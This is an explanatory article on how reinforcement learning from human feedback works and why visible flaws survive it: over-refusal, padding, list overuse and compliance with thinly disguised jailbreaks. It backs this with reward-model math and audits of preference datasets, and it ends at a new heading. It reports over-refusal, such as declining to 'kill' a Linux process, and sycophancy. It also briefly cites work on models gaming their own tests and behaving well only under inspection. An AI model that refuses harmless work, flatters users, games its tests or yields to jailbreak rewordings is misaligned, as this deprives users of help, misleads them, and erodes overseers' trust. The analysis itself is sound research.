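# Easily Detected Flaws in Models Trained on Human Feedback

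## How feedback training works and where it is said to fail

Feedback training teaches an AI model to produce answers that evaluators rate highly. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the evaluators are people. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers use it to turn a program that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests.

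Assistants trained this way have still kept some obvious faults. They have refused harmless requests, stretched one-line answers over several paragraphs, used lists where a sentence would do, and obeyed plainly harmful requests when users worded them oddly. People can spot these faults without special training. Yet many alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend) hold that feedback training fails mainly where evaluators cannot check the output. If they are right, the training should remove the obvious faults first.

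### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but has not learned to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

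The next stage is imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, just as it earlier learned to predict web pages. According to *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, this stage teaches the question-and-answer format and often also teaches the model to repeat particular sequences of tokens.

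Next, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater (a person paid to compare or score answers) picks the better one. The records of these choices are the preference data. Raters are asked for a choice, rather than a mark out of ten or a check against the right answer, because often no right answer exists. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder. Some chat applications also ask their users to choose between two answers. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that some developers train on those choices, while others only use them to measure how models compare.

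Raters cannot read the millions of answers that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual way to fit it, the Bradley-Terry model, treats the gap between two scores as a prediction of the rater's choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to fit its predictions to the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a fault that both answers share cancels out of the comparison.

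The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they measure by the KL divergence, a standard gauge of how far two sets of probabilities differ. A constant, β, sets the weight of the penalty. In a discussion under Buck Shlegeris's post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who posts as Buck, described where this process ends up in the ideal case. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score:

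new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose, for example, that the starting model can answer a prompt concisely or with padding, and pads nine times in ten. If the reward model gives both versions the same score, the formula leaves those odds unchanged. For the model to pad only one time in ten, the concise version must score about 4.4β higher. A smaller β reduces the advantage needed because it lets training move the model further from where it started. Optimization strength is how far the model moves toward higher scores. Real training runs only approximate the formula, but the example shows why a rater's mild dislike of something may not be enough to remove it.

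The last step depends entirely on the score, which is a substitute for what developers want. According to Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization*, RLHF assumes that the preferences of hired raters in a controlled setting mirror those of the people who will later use the product. Lambert also writes that imitation mostly teaches format, while training on preferences mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Padding and needless lists are faults of style, which preference training is supposed to govern, so their persistence is harder to excuse than a wrong date.

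### Who does the judging in 2026

Few leading developers still follow this sequence in its simple form. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) starts with InstructGPT, the March 2022 model that OpenAI trained with one round each of imitation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta repeated the feedback stage over several rounds, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek centred the training of its R1 model on reinforcement learning in which a program, rather than a human rater, checks the answers to mathematics and coding problems. Several of the 2026 recipes train separate specialist models, sometimes more than ten, and then merge their skills into one assistant. Most of these recipes still include training on preferences as one of several methods.

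The evaluator has changed too. An AI grader is a model that scores answers in place of a human rater. Lambert's 2026 *Lecture 7* describes AI feedback as having become the default after some early debate about whether it worked. Price was a major reason. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs $1 to $10 or more, and an AI judgment less than a cent.

People still do some of this work, though how much depends on the stage. Lambert thinks machine-written text has largely replaced human writing in the example answers that models learn to imitate. The evidence on preference data is mixed. Some academic studies found AI judgments about as good as human ones, while later work got the best results by sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model. The leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. No published study measures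 the balance between human and AI data across all kinds of task, so nobody outside the companies can give a percentage. Lambert also reports a rule of thumb among practitioners that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, and AI judgments are the reverse. That difference could matter a good deal for a visible flaw, because noise tends to average out over many comparisons, while a consistent bias toward long answers does not.

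The newest arrangement gives the AI grader a rubric, a written checklist of what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, places them third in a sequence, after reward models fitted to human comparisons and strong models acting as judges. According to the paper, methods for producing rubrics often still need reference answers or labelled preferences. People have to supply those, and often write the rubrics as well. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of the criteria that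 made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Katya's second project was closer to traditional rating and involved judging whether the chatbot in real conversations had followed instructions and struck a suitable tone. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

When an AI grader scores answers against a rubric, much of the human judgment happens earlier, when the rubric is written. A human rater who compares two answers can object to anything that looks wrong, including faults nobody anticipated, while a rubric writer has to foresee them. If the rubric covers facts and tone but not length, the AI grader has no instruction to mark down an answer for padding, however obvious.

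### The claim that failures lie where nobody can check

The idea that feedback is only as good as the evaluator is about as old as the method. In the introduction to the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan (2024) described it as a long-standing observation that RLHF runs into difficulty when models are smarter than the people giving feedback. A stronger version, called the verification claim here, is that feedback training fails *mainly* where evaluators cannot check the output.

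In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike drew a graph in which the difficulty of tasks that models can take on rises as AI progresses, while the difficulty of tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays roughly constant. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the two lines cross. When an audience member pressed the point, Leike agreed that alignment also needs solving for tasks people can evaluate, but expected RLHF to help a lot there and placed "the real difficulty" beyond the crossing point.

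Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the idea a mathematical form. They describe an AI's behaviour by its features, such as "the hand grasped the ball" or "the proof is correct". Each feature ω is present to some true degree λ(ω), and the evaluator values it at R(ω), which is negative for something unwelcome. The real worth of the behaviour is the sum of λ(ω) × R(ω) over all features. But the evaluator can only respond to the degree ε(ω) to which the feature *seems* to be present, so the feedback is the sum of ε(ω) × R(ω). Subtract one from the other and the error in the feedback is

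Σ (ε(ω) − λ(ω)) × R(ω)

The best-known example comes from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched on video, and sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it. The hand had not grasped the ball (λ = 0), but the evaluators believed it had (ε = 1) and rewarded it. Lang and Forré also cite later work in which language models led people who lacked time or skill to overrate the models' answers to questions and programming tasks.

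"Time or competence" covers two different limits. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics cannot check a proof at all, while a rater who cannot check a long answer in ninety seconds could do it with an hour. If "cannot check" includes everyone who was in a hurry, the verification claim becomes very hard to refute, since almost any missed fault will fit. The claim has content only if it concerns what evaluators are able to see, rather than what they bothered to look at.

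Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a memo for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, argues that overseeing a system less capable than oneself should not be very hard. If a person can read a transcript and judge whether it contains a problem, "you can easily obtain ground truth and iterate from there". This stops working when the system is smarter than its overseer, because the problems may be too subtle to catch. Hubinger thought in November 2025 that people could still understand what current models were doing by reading their transcripts, although some were long enough to make AI help convenient. If alignment only required training away "easily detectable behavioral issues", Hubinger would place it in the easiest of the scenarios under discussion, the one comparable to building a steam engine.

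Two cautions apply to this argument. Hubinger's examples of detectable issues include models gaming their own tests, which a specialist at the developer can detect and measure but an ordinary rater might well miss. A separate part of the essay also covers a failure that Hubinger does not trace to unverifiable output, in which models behave well under inspection for the wrong reasons and then behave badly elsewhere.

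### Faults that the overseer could have seen

Shlegeris's 2022 post draws an older and finer distinction between two kinds of oversight problem that would arise if developers trained a very powerful AI on feedback from unaided humans. In the first, the overseer doesn't know whether an action is good or bad, so the feedback fails to select for good actions. In the second, the overseer is wrong about whether it is good or bad, and the feedback selects for deceiving the overseer. A rater faced with an unreadable proof has the first problem, and the evaluators who watched the robot hand had the second.

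A rater can understand a padded answer and see that it is padded, so neither the limits of human understanding nor a false appearance explains the rater's approval. In Lang and Forré's terms, ε equals λ for any rater who looks, the error term for that feature is zero, and the feedback should count against padding exactly as much as the rater dislikes it. If padding survives anyway, the rater must not have looked, not have minded, or have objected without the training passing that objection on to the model. Lang and Forré leave a little room for this. They recognize that a person may see every feature correctly and still be unable to combine them into one overall value, which they list as a separate difficulty from misperception. For most of the paper, they set that difficulty aside and assume that evaluators can do it.

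Shlegeris's post was a quick summary of what might go wrong with a far more capable system, so omitting these faults was not necessarily an oversight. But the usual vocabulary has no term for them, so they need their own definition. An easily detected flaw is a fault that an ordinary rater who looked for it would recognise without expertise, tools or long study. Because the definition specifies a rater who looked for the fault, it still applies when every rater in a project missed it.

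The definition excludes invented citations, because somebody has to look them up. It also excludes subtle bugs in programs. Leike remarks that a person can confirm a bug fairly easily once somebody else points to the line, but finding it unprompted is a different task, and the definition requires finding it. A confident error about a well-known fact is a borderline case, because most raters would easily notice it but the few who share the mistake would not.

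Four kinds of flaw qualify and have left enough of a record to study.

- Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert's *Over Optimization* chapter reproduces an exchange in which a user asks how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a running program, and the assistant declines to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being".
- Padding is length that adds nothing, as when a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol and gets the number, a history of distillation and an offer to say more.
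- Overuse of lists is formatting that breaks connected thought into fragments, as when a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a sister and gets nine bullet points under three headings.
- Compliance with an obvious jailbreak is obedience to a harmful request in a thin disguise. A model that refuses to explain how to make a firebomb might explain it to somebody who asks how people made them in the old days.

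Hardly anyone would dispute that over-refusal and vulnerability to jailbreaks are faults. Padding and lists are less clear-cut, because some readers like long answers with headings, and a rater who chooses one may sincerely prefer it. Evidence of what raters chose is needed to tell whether they overlook these features or reward them.

The four flaws also differ in how many answers a person has to read to notice them. The refusal to kill a Linux process is absurd even as a single answer, and so is an explanation of firebombs if the rater also sees the request. The assistant's habit of using a bulleted list in nearly every answer is harder to spot, because any one list may suit its question. Somebody who reads fifty answers in a row will notice the habit within minutes, but somebody who sees one pair of answers at a time, for fifty unrelated prompts spread over a week, may never notice, particularly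 if both answers in most pairs are lists. Gross padding is visible in a single answer, while a general drift towards length shows only in the average.

A developer with thousands of answers can easily detect a flaw that shows only across many of them, but a rater can't easily do so. This difference matters when deciding what such a flaw is evidence against.

### Three readings of "mainly"

The verification claim can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one may leave the others afloat.

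The strictest reading is that a single run of feedback training removes every flaw raters can see. The arithmetic of the reward model makes this seem plausible, as long as raters notice a fault and dislike it enough. This reading is also the easiest to refute, since it would take only one finished model that still refuses ordinary requests of a kind its raters saw in training. A habit of making lists would be much weaker evidence against it, because no individual rater was in a good position to see the habit. I know of no prominent researcher who explicitly defends this reading, and Leike claims much less when he says that RLHF will help where people can evaluate.

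The second reading covers the whole series of releases. Developers ship a model, read its outputs, find the flaw and correct it in the next version. Hubinger makes this argument in describing iteration from ground truth, and the essay adds that alignment training in production still relies heavily on human iteration and review. Although a flaw in one model is no objection to this reading, it becomes a serious objection if it persists through several releases after the developer knew about it, so the habit of listing flaws is fully relevant here. Two things complicate the test. A developer may tolerate a known flaw because users like it or because fixing it makes something else worse, in which case its survival reflects a choice. A flaw may also disappear for reasons that have little to do with feedback training. Lambert points out that refusals also depend on the standing instructions that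 an application gives its model, and that modern chat products use separate filters to intercept prompts and replies.

The third, comparative reading is that failures are more common, or worse, where checking is hard. It can be true however many visible flaws there are, as long as the hidden ones outnumber or outweigh them. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's report on current models bears most directly on this reading. This reading is also the hardest to test, because people count the flaws they see, while a tally of hidden flaws includes only those that somebody managed to uncover. A simple count will therefore make easily checked work look worse by comparison than it is. Leike's talk describes a way around this problem, in which experimenters plant a subtle, hard-to-find flaw in a real answer, show some evaluators the original and others the altered version, and record how often they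 find what is wrong. The experimenters know about the planted flaw even when the evaluators miss it. This method measures how well people detect flaws of a given subtlety, but not how often a trained model produces them, and testing the comparative reading requires both.

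## What theory says about flaws that raters can see

Six things have to happen before feedback training removes a flaw that raters can see. One example of such a flaw is the assistant's refusal to kill a Linux process.

1. A case that shows the flaw occurs in training. Somebody has to send a prompt about killing a process, or something close to it, and the model has to refuse.
2. The rater notices. A tired rater may take a polite refusal for a sensible one.
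3. The rater marks it down. Someone whose instructions put safety first may see that the refusal is silly and choose it anyway.
4. The reward model learns the intended lesson. From the same choice it could instead learn to favour answers that contain code.
5. Training acts on the score, and the model is able to do better. If the model only ever refuses such prompts, the score has nothing better to reward.
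6. The developer gives the flaw enough weight, against competing aims such as refusing dangerous requests.

Whether the rater notices the flaw is the only item on the list that depends directly on whether evaluators can check the output. The other items can fail even when the flaw is obvious to anyone. The list is a rule of thumb, since a flaw can also disappear in other ways. For instance, a reward model may generalise from similar prompts, or the developer may rewrite the example answers that the model imitates.

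Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list many more problems in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They sort them by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, the assistant's training, or the joint training of the reward model and the assistant. They call a problem tractable if better RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if a full solution would need some other method. They admit that this distinction isn't sharp.

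Part of this taxonomy fits the verification claim well. Careless mistakes by raters count as tractable, even though pay per example encourages raters to cut corners and different raters can make the same mistake. People's inability to judge difficult work counts as fundamental. But Casper and colleagues also classify as fundamental two problems that can occur without an evaluator being fooled or unable to judge the work. A reward model can learn the wrong lesson from correctly labelled data, and an assistant can behave badly after release even if every reward in training was correct. A flaw that anyone could see may therefore still have a fundamental cause.

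The taxonomy has no clear place for the developer's priorities. The nearest entries cover the instructions for raters and the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback. Lambert gives priorities a larger role, arguing that it is inaccurate to blame the training method for the refusals that made Meta's Llama 2 notorious. In Lambert's view, the developer's data guidelines and the training together aimed for a chosen balance between safety and other abilities, but the result could still miss it.

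### How a mild preference becomes a habit

The Bradley-Terry model predicts raters' choices from the gap between two answers' scores, and it can also be used to infer the gap from the choices. If raters choose A over B with probability P, the score gap that fits their choices is ln(P / (1 − P)). In the ideal case, training then multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(strength × r), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Strength is 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty, so a lighter penalty means stronger training.

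Suppose that half of the starting model's answers are long, and that raters pick the long answer 60% of the time when all else is equal. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, so each unit of strength multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5. At strength 1, 60% of answers are long, which matches the raters' own split. The share rises to 88% at strength 5 and 98% at strength 10. At that strength, the trained model almost never writes a short answer, even though raters chose the short one 40% of the time.

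This kind of change also adds very little KL divergence. Going from 50% to 98% long answers adds about 0.61 nats (the usual unit), and no change to an evenly split yes-or-no habit can add more than 0.69. Picking the best-scoring of 1,000 answers, a common alternative to reinforcement learning, adds about 5.9. A KL limit loose enough to allow other improvements will therefore easily allow a change of habit.

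A flaw can also persist when raters dislike it. If the starting model writes long answers 90% of the time and raters pick the short answer 60% of the time, the share of long answers falls only to 86% at strength 1 and 54% at strength 5.

Rater error can make this worse, especially when it is consistently biased in one direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stress during rating work may be one source of such bias, which could distort the scores even if raters worked independently. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but do not conclude that stress shaped any particular model.

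Under the Bradley-Terry model, even random inattention shrinks the reward gap between flawed and sound answers. Suppose raters would reject a flawed answer 90% of the time if they noticed the flaw, but they notice it in only half of the pairs and choose at random in the rest. They then reject the flawed answer 70% of the time overall, and the reward gap falls from 2.2 to 0.85. Collecting more comparisons will not restore the larger gap, because it only makes the estimate of the 70% rate more precise.

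### When a feature grows with training

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so raters seldom see a long and a short version of the same text. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens to a feature in the general case. Their subject is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the main theorem applies to any feature with a bounded numerical measure. Let g be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Training changes the average of g by exactly

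Cov(g, e^(strength × r)) / Z

The covariance (a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together) is calculated over the starting model's answers to a given prompt. Z is the average of e^(strength × r) over the same answers. A feature spreads when the answers that have it also tend to have high reward weights, whatever the reason for the connection. For example, long answers might score well because raters enjoy length, or because the model's more careful answers happen to be long.

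When training is weak, the exponential is close to a straight line and the result becomes much simpler:

change in average g ≈ strength × Cov(g, r)

For a yes-or-no feature found in a share p of answers, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between answers with the feature and answers without it. In the length example that is 0.25 × 0.405, or about 0.10, so the formula correctly predicts a rise of ten percentage points at strength 1. But the formula is an approximation that is accurate only for weak training. At strength 5 it predicts a rise of 51 points, to more than 100%, while the true rise is 38 points.

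The factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers with the feature, measures how able the model is to do better. It is largest when half of the answers have the feature and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. For a flaw that appears in 99 answers out of 100, the factor is about 0.01, so weak training will barely reduce the flaw even if raters hate it.

Only comparisons between an answer with the feature and one without it can create the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap has the same sign as the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs.

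The proofs describe an idealised process. The covariance formula holds for a given reward only if training reaches the exact optimum. Connecting that reward to raters' choices also requires unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores.

The paper includes counterexamples showing that a feature which grows under weak training can shrink under stronger training. Suppose every long answer scores 1, while 99% of short answers score 0 and the other 1% score 10. Long answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.1, and from an even split their share rises to 52% at strength 0.1. At strength 1 it falls to about 1%, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the few short answers that score 10. Similarly, a few flawed answers with extremely high scores can come to dominate under strong training, even if flawed answers score badly on average.

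Long answers can have a lower average score than short ones even if raters usually choose them. Suppose 95% of long answers beat a short one 60% of the time, but the other 5% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose the long answer in 57% of pairs, yet long answers score about 0.08 lower on average, and weak training makes them rarer. Raters' choices may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model at all, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For such choices, the paper gives an example with four answers where the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs favours a feature but the best-fitting reward counts against it. The percentage of pairs in which raters choose the long answer is therefore good evidence about their taste, but it does not settle whether training will make long answers more common.

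Shapira and colleagues also tested the mechanism on public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user pressed for a wrong answer, and generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This moderately supports the direction of the effect. However, the test concerns false beliefs rather than length or refusals, and choosing among finished answers is simpler than reinforcement learning.

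### Pushing too hard on an imperfect score

A reward model only estimates quality, and strong training can exploit its errors. Researchers call the result over-optimization, in which the score keeps improving while the quality it stands for gets worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse at the same task on new ones. An over-optimized model earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score doesn't measure quality exactly.

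Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, whose labels would have cost too much. They trained other reward models, most of them far smaller, on the gold model's choices and then optimised an assistant against those. The gold score rose and then fell, while the score from the reward model used in training kept rising. After reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d × (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted to the data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

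The gold model's scores were correct by definition, so inattentive or deceived evaluators cannot explain the decline. Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate one likely cause. If longer answers are always better within the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They mention that in other, similar experiments they saw optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable. The main experiments, however, tracked scores and do not identify which faults appeared as the gold score fell. They also leave out any mismatch between raters' choices and what people want.

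Over-optimization also occurs in methods that train an assistant directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Correcting for length did not fix it and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain in true quality cannot exceed

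σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p reflects how useful comparisons on one prompt are for another. The predicted dependence on data closely fitted results from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by a simulated rater, even after enough noise was added to flip a third of the labels. If p is 1 and data is the limiting factor, going from 50,000 comparisons to 500,000 raises the ceiling by only about 10%. The formula concerns overall quality, so it can't be used to calculate how many comparisons would remove one particular flaw, but it suggests that collecting more of the same data is an expensive way to remove one.

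### Prompts that raters never see

A more targeted fix needs prompts that expose the flaw, and these may be rare. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is of a kind that sets off an absurd refusal, and the developer collects 50,000 comparisons on randomly chosen prompts. The chance that at least one such prompt appears is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 39%

More likely than not, no rater sees the problem. The developer would need about 300,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt.

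One appearance may not be enough either. If the model refuses these prompts 95% of the time, only 9.5% of pairs will contain one refusal and one real answer, and the reward model can't learn from the rest whether answering is better than refusing. The chance of getting even one useful pair from the 50,000 comparisons is then under 5%. After release, a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would receive about 1,000 such prompts daily, so users would soon find the flaw. A coverage failure is a flaw that persists because training contained too few cases that reveal it.

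The calculation leaves out two things that help developers. They can search for difficult prompts instead of drawing them at random, and what a model learns from one prompt can apply to others. A reward model that has learned to penalise refusals to help somebody "shoot" a portrait may also penalise refusals to help somebody "kill" a process. How far this learning generalises is an empirical question. It matters most for jailbreaks, since no training set will contain every wording of a harmful request.

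### Fixing a flaw and finding its cause

The obvious remedy for a flaw is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that has it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps a feature from becoming more common. In the length example, it is 0.405 for each long answer, which holds the share of long answers at 50%. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect the feature during training, which is easy for length and much harder for sycophancy.

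Penalizing one flaw can also make a model worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with increasing penalties on length. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty did not raise confidence or lower accuracy. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial assistants. Still, a developer facing that trade-off might reasonably accept some padding.

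Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testers cannot tell whether a correction to a reward model worked, overshot or moved the problem to another feature by testing the corrected model on a fixed set of answers, even if they know the real quality of every answer. Testers need to look at what the assistant writes after training and measure features other than the one the correction targeted. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to certify that the correction had worked.

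Working out why a released model has a flaw is harder still. Lambert says that which training errors cause the visible failures of chat models is an open research question, and lists several candidates, including reward models that cannot fit the preferences and imperfect optimization of the assistant. The formula for ideal training shows why the finished model is a poor guide to the cause. Each row below ends with the same share of long answers.

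| Long answers before training | Raters choose the long answer | Strength | Long answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 5 | 88% |
| 50% | 88% | 1 | 88% |
| 88% | 50% | any | 88% |
| 98.3% | 40% | 5 | 88% |

Training can produce the same long-winded assistant whether raters love length, mildly like it, don't notice it or dislike it. Theory cannot establish which condition failed in a real model. That requires evidence from the training process, above all the starting model's answers, the raters' choices and the reward model's scores.

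## What raters chose in preference data

Researchers and some companies have published large sets of raters' choices, so outsiders can inspect this part of training more easily than the rest. To audit the data, they pick a feature that a program can recognise, such as length or bulleted lists, and check how often raters chose the answer with more of it.

### How often the longer answer won

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the chosen answer in open preference datasets is the longer one 56–63% of the time. The figures come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which tested how often always picking the longer answer would predict the chosen one. Only one of its three datasets records comparisons by raters.

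| Dataset | Comparisons | What decided the winner | Longer answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 | Human raters | 55.7% |
| Stack | 100,000 | Upvotes on a technical question site | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 40,000 | Instructions telling a model to write a better or a worse answer | 63.1% |

The figure for human raters is therefore the lowest. The RLCD figure describes how a model writes, since the answers it wrote to be helpful tended to be longer.

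A 55.7% preference for long answers is mild. But under the formula for ideal training, with all else equal, a model that started with an even split between long and short answers would give long ones 76% of the time at strength 5 and 91% at strength 10.

The simple percentage also gives a pair that differs by one word the same weight as a pair that differs by 300. *BA-DPO* (2026) separates pairs with large length differences from the rest in MultiPref, another public preference dataset. In 58.7% of the judgments, one answer had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, and the longer one won 73% of the time. If raters split evenly on the remaining pairs, the longer answer would win about 64% overall, so a modest total can hide a strong preference. Average lengths can hide even more, because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. *Preference learning in shades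 of gray* (2026) reports a mean of 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones, but such similar averages don't show that raters were nearly indifferent to length.

AI graders may choose longer answers more often than people do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which collects human choices between long-form answers, also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases, and in 248 of them (59%) it picked the longer answer while the person picked the concise one.

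### Votes on LMArena

LMArena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and now Arena, is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the models by their scores. In August 2024 its operators added style to the calculation, as they describe in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024):

log-odds that A beats B = score(A) − score(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

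Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, lists, headers or bold text), divided by their combined total for that feature and then put on a common scale. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers are short than when they are long. Each γ is the estimated effect of one feature on the vote.

Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of extra length raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 56%. When the operators left length out of the analysis, the effect of lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that much of the voters' apparent preference for lists came from answers with lists being longer.

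The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. The leading model stayed first, so style explained only part of the ranking. The operators warn that the analysis is observational. For example, a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right, so the regression may count some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning as an effect of length.

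Formatting looks more important in the broadest audit so far. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven datasets without choosing in advance which features to look for. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's in each pair, and trained a small network to describe the difference using about four of 32 recurring features. A language model then named the features, and a regression estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the difference in word count held constant.

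On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text together raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about people's values, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the chance of winning by 48 points. These effects are much larger than those LMSYS found, but the two methods are hard to compare. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, and treated formatting on LMArena as a single feature. Their result applies to open-ended conversations, where style can matter most.

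Tone affects votes too. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to answers of every other tone except mildly negative.

### Refusals and evasive answers

LMArena voters disliked refusals more than anything else Movva and colleagues measured in that dataset. Refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. In the clearest examples, one model correctly refused a toxic request, the other often wrote something unsafe, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer, so they were not mainly objecting to models refusing harmless requests. An assistant trained on these votes would learn to comply with plainly harmful requests.

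In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, crowdworkers instead preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. Engaging with such a request, rather than refusing it, lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method that uses an AI grader to train for harmlessness, reported the same year that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, and that the company's earlier assistant had become evasive as a result.

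A rater looking for the safer of two answers has good reason to pick an evasive one, because an answer with almost no content contains nothing dangerous. Evasiveness then persists in the trained model because raters did not mark it down, even though they noticed it.

This preference doesn't directly explain the refusal to kill a Linux process, because the crowdworkers rewarded evasion on *harmful* prompts. Elsewhere in HH-RLHF, they marked down answers that deflected or expressed uncertainty instead of answering directly, also by 14 points. Their choices could produce over-refusal only if the model learned to extend evasion from harmful prompts to harmless ones that resemble them. The audit is compatible with that explanation but cannot confirm it.

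An audit that pools all prompts may miss that raters reward refusal on some prompts and punish it on others, because the two effects can cancel out. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that refusal did little to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, which could reflect either this cancellation or indifference among raters. Movva and colleagues note that developers often mix datasets for training, and a mixture of LMArena and HH-RLHF would reward opposite responses to the same kind of request.

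### A preference for familiar text

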